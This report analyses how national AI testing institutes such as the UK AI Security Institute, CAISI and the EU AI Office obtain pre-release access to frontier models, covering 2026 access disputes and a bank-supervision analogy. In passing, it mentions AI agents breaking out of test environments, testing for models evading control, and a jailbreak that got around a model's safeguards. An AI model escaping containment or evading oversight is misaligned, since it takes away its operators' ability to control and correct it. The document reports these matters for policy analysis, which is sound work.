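# Coordinating national regulators' access to a frontier AI model before release

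## Who tests frontier models before release, and by what right

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train these models. They release a model either as a service that runs on their own computers or by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Since late 2023, governments have set up bodies to test frontier models, in some cases before release. These bodies have various names and few of them are regulators, so this report calls them all "institutes". None of them owns the models it tests, so developers decide who gets access, sometimes under pressure from their own government. Any plan for several countries to share early access, meaning access before release for testing, has to start from what access each institute has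 today and on what basis.

### What the tests look for

Much of the testing concerns misuse. In a cyber evaluation, testers have a model try to find flaws in software or break into a practice network, and they record how far it gets without help. In biology and chemistry, they often measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it, such as working out the steps to make a toxin. The other large subject is loss of control, the possibility that a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies whether systems can carry out AI research on their own, copy themselves, manipulate people or otherwise evade control. It also tests how well developers' safeguards (the refusals and filters around a model) work.

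The main advantage of testing a model before release is that the developer has more options for responding to the results. It can retrain the model, strengthen a filter, delay the launch or sell at first only to selected customers. After release, attackers can use the model too, and published weights cannot be recalled. The UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that AISI had tested over 30 models and that its findings had led to "tangible changes" before deployment, but gave no example. Early testers may also get access that the public never has. The American institute, CAISI, often receives models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This lets evaluators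 measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

Early access still has limits. The release candidate, the version the developer intends to release, may exist only shortly before launch, and an institute that tested an earlier version has tested something slightly different. Models can also be dangerous before release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) counts AI agents that broke out of test environments among recent incidents and lists weak controls on training and internal use as a gap in the UK's rules. An institute that sees only release candidates would miss such incidents.

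### The institutes and the footing of each

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. DSIT (2026), the science department that then housed it, reported in its annual accounts that AISI had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. Those agreements have no statutory basis. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will get a model before release or that anything will be done when its assessment differs from the company's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on goodwill. This is true even where an agreement has been signed, since AISI has no legal power to compel a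 developer that changes its mind.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the new abbreviation also appears in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments from late November. The change of wording follows Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which has also led NASA to revise public pages, including Friesen (2024), *What is Super Intelligence?*. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI. The older abbreviation, CAISI, is still used on many NIST pages and in nearly everything outsiders have written about the body, and it is less confusing than the new one.

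CAISI's mandate is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its stated focus is on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. AISI's programme is wider and also covers alignment (whether a model reliably behaves as its makers intend) and the influence of AI on people's views. CAISI also has a much smaller budget than AISI. Members of Congress, in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), put its latest allocation at $10 million. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives a slightly higher starting figure of $11.0 million and a plan to reach $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, which would still be less than half of AISI's budget. However, CAISI also draws on evaluators from other parts of the US government through an interagency group called the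 TRAINS Taskforce, so its own budget understates US testing capacity.

Unlike other testers, the European Commission's AI Office has a legal basis for its access. The EU AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by demanding access to a model and evaluating it. The duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and the Act gives the Commission no general right to inspect models that a laboratory in California is still training. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, by the Commission's count, but testing is only part of the office's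 work.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within a public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. In May 2024, Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which state funders had set up two years earlier with S$50 million. Canada followed in November 2024, committing C$50 million over five years to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, also abbreviated CAISI. These three smaller institutes began as centres for research and guidance, with no power to demand access to a model. To see an unreleased model, they need an invitation from its developer or from a larger institute whose agreements allow it to include them.

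### The agreements, from Bletchley to 2026

In November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park, governments and leading developers agreed for the first time that governments have a role in testing the next generation of models. The tests would cover risks to national security, safety and society, both before and after deployment. Governments including the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU endorsed a short statement to this effect on the second day, as did developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. China attended the summit but did not join the statement. The statement was not binding and did not settle which government would test which model, and a set of separate deals followed.

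The closest thing to a precedent for pooled early access is one of these deals, signed by the British and American institutes in April 2024. According to AISI's summary, they agreed to test advanced models jointly and to share research insights, model access and staff. Sharing model access is a large commitment, and the two governments said little about how they would meet it. The joint exercise they announced at the time was to use a publicly accessible model, which they could test without anyone's permission.

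Anthropic gave its Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the UK's AISI before release in June 2024, and AISI passed its findings to the American institute under their new partnership. The two institutes later carried out a joint pre-deployment evaluation, which NIST records in its list of updates, but by then the American institute had signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. So neither government had to rely on the partnership alone to give the other access to a model that the developer had shown only to the first, and the public record does not show whether it could have.

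Those American agreements, made in August 2024, gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The briefing also lists two weaknesses: the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, and they did not cover every frontier company. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

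The newer round of agreements, announced on 5 May 2026, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. (The British figure of 30 is a number of models, not evaluations, so the two are not comparable.) The new agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST says evaluators "from across government" may take part, which in context means the US government, and does not mention foreign evaluators in its announcement. A shared arrangement built on these contracts would probably need the developer's consent for each additional evaluator, unless the developer has agreed otherwise in writing.

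### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order is about defending government systems and infrastructure against AI-assisted attack, and only section 3 deals with access to frontier models. That section directed the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA), and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework within 60 days.

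The classified test is a "benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and a model that crosses its threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The definition does not cover biology, chemistry or loss of control.

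Under the framework a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", subject to confidentiality, security and intellectual-property terms;
- work with the government to choose those trusted partners, who then have early access themselves.

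Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, which may come some time before the public launch, although Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes them as a period before public release. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would be within the terms. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

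Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The American government therefore has early access by agreement, much as the British government does. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. That assessment is right about the text, but the companies' home government has other ways to put pressure on them. In the same month, it subjected two Anthropic models to export controls, which in effect took them off the market, and developers may consider this when deciding whether to volunteer.

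Outsiders know little about how the framework operates. In early August the White House had no plans to publish it, and on 9 September more than two dozen advocacy groups were still asking for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check on errors. There are also no published criteria for who may be a trusted partner. The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in late September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

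Because of the secrecy, a foreign institute cannot tell from public documents whether a given model is under American review or when that review will end, so it cannot plan its own. The order does not mention foreign governments or their institutes. Perhaps AISI could qualify as a trusted partner, since the order neither includes nor rules out allied governments, but the Congressional Research Service's example of the term is critical infrastructure companies. Foreign institutes have worked with CAISI, but under section 3 an intelligence agency makes the decision on cyber capability, and CAISI's parent department is only consulted.

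### What the Network shares

Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their institutes. The resulting Network first met in San Francisco that November, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US as its founding members. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its members compare methods, publish guidance such as a list of key practices and open questions in measurement, and run joint testing exercises. Several national institutes also use Inspect, the open-source evaluation software that AISI wrote.

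Membership in the Network does not give an institute a right to any unreleased model. An institute can share a test it has written, but it cannot share a model, because the model belongs to the developer and the institute holds it on the developer's terms. The Network cannot override those terms because it rests on a statement of intent rather than a treaty. Membership does help a small institute build competence, which may make a developer more willing to grant it access later, but competence alone does not secure access.

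### Home and host authorities

Bank supervisors distinguish between home and host authorities, and the terms carry over to AI with some adjustment. The home authority is that of the country where the developer is based, and a host authority is that of any other country where people use the model. A home authority can reach the developer directly through its courts, its export rules and its ordinary dealings with a domestic company, while a host authority can at most regulate what the company sells or does on its territory. The UK is a host for most frontier models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that the majority of the most advanced ones come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. The EU is also mostly a host, but it has an AI statute.

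A country's role depends on the model. The United States is the home authority for OpenAI and a host for Z.ai, a Chinese company. NIST lists Z.ai's GLM-5.2 among CAISI's assessments, but CAISI could examine it only after release, when Z.ai had published the weights for everyone. Some developers have more than one plausible home. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent, and NIST counts it among the "leading U.S. AI labs". Any shared arrangement would need a rule for such cases, since the choice of home determines which authority leads.

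The home authority's aims also affect what it shares. Part of CAISI's official task is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An institute with those instructions may share more freely with AISI, which does not regulate, than with the AI Office, which does. A home government can also block a host's access, regardless of relations between the two institutes. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access resumed. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models and said this followed work with developers "and the US Government".

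## Who got early access in 2026 and who was refused

At the start of 2026, developers chose which governments could test their models early. By September the White House was choosing too, at least for American developers. The change happened over a few launches, most of them by Anthropic. A shared arrangement would have to satisfy both the developer and its home government.

### Mythos Preview and the EU, April and May

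On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered better than most people at finding security flaws. It feared that a general release would make large-scale AI-assisted attacks more likely, so it gave the model only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the members were 12 American technology companies (including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon) and 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name.

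The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model and published its results within a week of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second practice network, built around industrial systems, because it got stuck in the office-computing part. Neither network had active defenders, so AISI concluded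 only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

The British government could use these findings at once, and Narayan said that AISI had already acted on them. EU bodies had much less information. POLITICO spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI gained some idea of how the model worked from those talks but did not get to run it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office already had a dialogue with Anthropic under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but it did not say whether the dialogue covered Mythos.

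AISI's results were public, so European agencies knew roughly how capable the model was. But they could not run the model against their own systems, check AISI's figures or try a task that AISI had left out.

Anthropic itself chose to include AISI and leave out the Europeans, and The Decoder reports no explanation from the company. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the EU AI Act, said the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market, a step that would have brought binding duties. The Decoder puts more weight on expertise. AISI had the technical staff and good relationships with the laboratories, while the AI Office had struggled to hire under rigid pay rules and slow recruitment.

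A lack of expertise did not put off every developer. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The AI Office was presumably little better staffed than in April, but OpenAI was offering the model for defence rather than for pre-release evaluation. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to ensure that Europe's institutions, utilities and infrastructure were "properly defended". Defenders can use a model to find holes in their own networks even after launch. LaCasse also notes a commercial side to the offer, since Anthropic's competitors were presenting themselves as alternatives.

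The EU's talks with Anthropic made little progress. In early May the company declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that her office's discussions had not led to access. At the end of the month Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for the model in person, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). AISI had meanwhile moved on to testing a newer version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to clear all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

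Some people in Brussels thought the gap mattered less than the headlines suggested. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the same committee that companies were already fixing their own flaws with less sophisticated models that anyone could buy. That is a fair point about defence, but less sophisticated models don't help an institute judge how dangerous the newest one is.

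### The export directive, June and July

On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that Mythos 5 would go first to Glasswing partners, "in collaboration with the US government". According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic staff together spent thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards.

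On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department.

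The directive cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak" of Fable 5, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. As far as the company could tell, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new launches across the industry. This is one side of the technical argument, from a company with an obvious interest in getting its product back. Anthropic did agree that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

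For a shared access arrangement, the scope of the directive matters more than who was right about the jailbreak. A ban on access by "any foreign national" covers the staff of every foreign institute, and would even cover a foreign evaluator on secondment to CAISI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. AISI's part in the testing before launch did not protect it from such an order, and a contract between a developer and a foreign institute would not either, because the developer has to obey the law of its home country.

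The restrictions eased in stages. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organisations (Moon, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026). Both models were back by 1 July. Fable 5 had a new filter that blocked the technique in question "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). In July, AISI was running Mythos 5 in its cyber evaluations (AI Security Institute, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

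ENISA waited longer for access. In April, the EU lacked Anthropic's consent to use Mythos. Anthropic later invited ENISA to use the model, but on 1 July the Commission confirmed that, following the American export ban, the invitation had still not turned into "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

Later that month, there were signs that the American government's role would outlast the directive. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating who could use the most restricted models. The government had to approve Anthropic's list of Glasswing partners and the list for Daybreak, a similar programme at OpenAI. The White House said that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed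 this. If the sources were right, a foreign institute that wanted a restricted model had to persuade the American government as well as the company.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request, September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, along with a general version, Fable 5.1. AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before release, though comparable American organisations did. According to the Financial Times, as summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute until after launch. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, also describes the decision as a first for Anthropic's models.

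Anthropic gave no public reason at the time. Its announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The wording suggests that the government had a say, but it does not show who made the decision. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist to stay in line with the administration. In public, however, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

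ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks. By then the model was three months old and Anthropic had already replaced it with Mythos 5.1. For a short time, neither ENISA nor the British body had access to the new model.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to that week's launches and says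 this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

By the time of Politico's report, these models were already on sale, so AISI could use them like any other customer. It had lost the chance to influence them before launch, and it could not count on getting versions with the safeguards off.

A senior administration official told Politico that the White House made the request to be sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners. The official also justified it by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy claim is hard to reconcile with other events that year. AISI had worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the same weeks as the US government, and it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release less than a month earlier. US agencies may always have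 gone first by a few days without anyone outside noticing, but it is more likely that the White House had turned an informal practice into a firm rule or was describing a new rule as an old one.

It is also unclear whether the request explains why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House ordered companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Stan is more cautious, writing that the White House "asked" and that Anthropic "appears to have agreed so far". Politico's report came more than three weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1, but the request may be older. If Butcher has the order of events right, the home government made the decision in both September cases. If not, Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 on its own, perhaps because it expected the White House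 to object. Either way, AISI had no decision to appeal, since neither the company nor the government had published one.

### The reversal, and what AISI has tested since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. Butcher credits Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying and says that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico's story had named only Anthropic and OpenAI. If the restriction did cover Google DeepMind, an American request was keeping a London-based developer from showing its models to the British government. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the change more narrowly, saying that American developers could now give AISI early access "without running afoul" of the administration. On this account, the White House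 stopped objecting and left the choice to the developers, without promising AISI anything.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the gap between the newspaper reports of 24 September and 11 October. That figure probably understates how long AISI's access was in doubt, because the reversal was reported 40 days after Mythos 5.1 launched.

AISI's later publications show that early testing resumed. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on the institute's "pre-deployment testing", which included a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber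 Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported tests of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. That report does not say whether AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, but it shows that OpenAI was again giving the institute more access than ordinary customers get.

### Securing the home country first, or a national privilege

The administration's explanation for the September request deserves serious consideration, but it applies better to a wide release than to a loan to AISI, which wants the model in order to test it. A model that finds security flaws faster than people do gives an advantage to whoever holds it first, and US agencies need time to search their own networks before more people have it. Executive Order 14409 also puts US agencies ahead of "trusted partners". If the need for time is the only reason for the request, a foreign institute gets access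 a few weeks late. Each additional tester adds a place from which access might leak, but the official who spoke to Politico did not make that argument.

Others think safety testing is becoming a national privilege. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come", according to The Next Web. McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so it may see a British-led network of institutes that depend on American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He added that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than the next two years "is unserious". In a social media post, Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed the withholding on British regulation of online speech. That is one person's view, but it suggests how access to models could become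 a bargaining chip in disputes unrelated to AI safety.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, the United States also loses, because the fixes developers make after AISI's tests protect American users too.

Shortly after Mythos 5.1 launched, The Next Web suggested that the episode would look like an exception if AISI got Anthropic's next frontier model before release. If it did not, and OpenAI also withheld early access, AISI would be losing the access its work depends on. AISI apparently did not get early access to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September, but it did get early access to Mythos 5.2 in November.

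The way the hold ended is evidence against the administration's explanation that the United States only wanted to test first. If that were true, the hold on each model should have lifted when US agencies finished with it. Instead, press accounts describe a change of policy after a minister's lobbying and do not mention a completed review. The EU's experience is also evidence against the explanation, because ENISA was testing the older model while American organisations had the newer one. However, a government determined to keep all testing at home is unlikely to have lifted the hold on AISI within weeks. Most likely, Washington has no settled rule and instead tolerates foreign testers it trusts, interrupts them when it is worried, and listens when an ally complains. This is less of a problem for the UK than for a country with a smaller institute and less influence in Washington. A published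 time limit on the US review would do most to settle whether foreign institutes are only waiting their turn, because an institute still waiting after the limit would know that there was another reason for the delay.

The table lists the year's launches in date order. A dash means that the coverage names no body that was left out.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Who had access | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
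| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Announced 7 April | 12 named US companies, 40 other organisations, AISI | AI Office; Germany's BSI, which had talks only |
| Unnamed cyber model (OpenAI) | Offered in May | European Commission, by offer | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Launched 9 June, suspended 12 June, back by 1 July | US government and AISI before launch; general public after it | All customers during the suspension |
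| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Launched 9 June, suspended 12 June, back for selected organisations from late June | Glasswing partners; AISI by July; ENISA from September | All customers during the suspension; ENISA until September |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | About the start of September | AISI before release | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Launched 1 September | A set of US organisations | AISI before release; ENISA |
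| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Launched 22 September | General public after launch | AISI before release, according to press reports |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Launched 9 November | AISI before release; approved organisations after it | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | AISI results published 1 December | AISI, with cyber safeguards disabled; timing not stated | – |

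## How bank supervisors share oversight of one bank

Bank supervisors have been working since the 1970s on how several countries can oversee one company headquartered in only one of them. They now usually do this through a supervisory college, a standing group of the home and host supervisors of one cross-border bank. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision issues the guidance on colleges. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described the Committee as the main forum for international coordination of bank supervision since its creation in 1974. The Committee says its decisions have "no legal force" and that it relies on its members' commitments (Basel Committee, 2026, in the press release for its latest guidelines). In this respect it is more like the Network of AI institutes than the EU's AI Office.

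Harbour Bank, an invented example, has its head office in country A. It owns a bank in country B that does about a third of the group's business, and another in country C that does only 3% but is the largest lender there. It also has an office in country D that lends to local companies with money from head office.

### Branches, subsidiaries and the group as a whole

The banks in B and C are subsidiaries, which are separate companies that Harbour wholly or mostly owns. Each has its own capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The office in D is a branch, which has no legal existence separate from Harbour Bank.

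This legal difference largely determines what each host supervisor can do. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) divides the work according to this difference and whether the risk concerns solvency or liquidity. A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts, and liquid if it can pay what it owes when it is due. For Harbour, the division would be as follows.

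| Risk | Subsidiaries in B and C | Branch in D |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency | Shared: the supervisors in B and C watch the local company, and A's watches its effect on the group | Mainly A's supervisor; D's has a general duty to monitor |
| Liquidity | Mainly the supervisors in B and C | Mainly D's supervisor, but always a concern for A's, since head office often controls a branch's funds |
| Foreign exchange | Home and host jointly | Home and host jointly |

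D's supervisor cannot judge the branch's solvency by examining the branch, because the branch is solvent exactly when Harbour as a whole is. Some countries make foreign branches keep a minimum investment locally, but in the Committee's view this does not change the principle. D's supervisor leads on the branch's liquidity because it knows local markets better than A's supervisor does, but for most other purposes it depends on what A's supervisor tells it. B's supervisor is in a stronger position because it oversees a company incorporated under B's law, which must meet B's requirements whatever A's supervisor thinks of the group.

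A's supervisor, as the home supervisor, has to consider all the risks the bank runs, wherever in the group they sit. This is called consolidated supervision. Suppose that the subsidiary in B and the branch in D have both lent heavily to the same shipping company. Neither loan would alarm a supervisor who saw only one of them, but together they might cause the bank to fail, and only someone with a view of the whole group would notice. The host supervisors still have their own duties under consolidated supervision. The Committee recognised in 1983 that the approach had practical limits. Bank secrecy laws in some countries might keep information from the home supervisor, and differences in currencies, time zones and local rules made it hard to supervise liquidity for a whole group.

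The 1983 text also has two basic rules: no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision, and the supervision should be adequate. If A's supervisor doubts that C's can supervise adequately, it should extend its own supervision as far as practicable or be prepared to discourage Harbour from staying in C. Likewise, a host that finds the home supervisor inadequate may restrict the foreign bank or keep it out.

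### From the 1975 Concordat to the 2026 guidelines

The Basel Committee first set out guidelines for this kind of cooperation in its *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (September 1975), usually known as the Concordat. The 1983 principles replaced that text and added consolidated supervision, because the central bank governors to whom the Committee reported had by then accepted that nobody could be sure of a bank's soundness without examining its business worldwide. A supplement on practical matters followed in 1990. The Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992) describes the Concordat as recommended guidelines that members undertook to work towards "according to the means available to them".

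Groups of supervisors had cooperated over particular banks for decades, but many became formal colleges only in the years just before the 2008 financial crisis, and more colleges formed after it. The Basel Committee issued a draft of its first set of college principles, *Good Practice Principles on Supervisory Colleges*, in March 2010 and published the final version that October. It promised to review the principles after about two years.

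The review led to the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014), which the Committee said reflected "more realistic expectations of how colleges typically function". The revision put more weight on continuous contact between meetings. It asked home supervisors to balance the involvement of hosts against the effectiveness of the core group, and to be open with individual hosts about how they chose its members. The Committee also cut the number of principles from eight to seven by dropping a separate principle on risks to the financial system as a whole. Each college deals with a single bank, and the Committee said it had never meant colleges to be the main place for coordinating policy on the wider system.

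The current text, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026), is a chapter in a larger collection. The chapter is dated 1 January 2026, although the Committee released the collection in draft on 26 February. The Committee did not intend to change policy. According to its consultation paper on the draft, *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), the collection brings together existing guidance, cuts its volume by about 75% and adds no new expectations. The Bank of Japan gave notice of the final version in November. The draft chapter follows the 2014 principles closely, often word for word, so its substance is more than a decade old.

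In 1975, bank supervisors agreed on who was responsible for what, 35 years before the Basel Committee published general principles for running a supervisory college. Governments that want to share early access to AI models have so far done little of the work of dividing responsibilities, and they have not agreed which institute is responsible for testing which model.

### How the home supervisor runs a college

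The seven principles cover a college's objectives, its structure, information-sharing, communication channels, joint work, dealings with the bank, and preparation for a crisis. The home supervisor does most of the practical work.

A's supervisor first designs the college, in discussion with the hosts and with Harbour where appropriate. It chooses the members at its own discretion, but the Committee suggests two sets of factors to consider. The first set concerns the host country's importance to the group. B's supervisor would qualify easily, since a large part of Harbour's risk sits in B. A country might also qualify if the bank runs a regional headquarters or a central risk department there. The second set concerns the bank's importance to the host country. These factors include its market share and whether the host has identified it as a domestic systemically important bank, one whose failure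 would damage the country's financial system. C's supervisor would rely on this second set, because losing the subsidiary in C would hardly hurt Harbour but could be a disaster for C.

The guidance gives limited protection to a host supervisor excluded from the college. The home supervisor should be as open as possible about its membership criteria and should explain the exclusion if the host asks. It should also consider other ways to keep the host informed, such as direct contact or workshops on particular topics. The guidance gives the host no right of appeal, but a similar duty to explain would have entitled AISI to a reason when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

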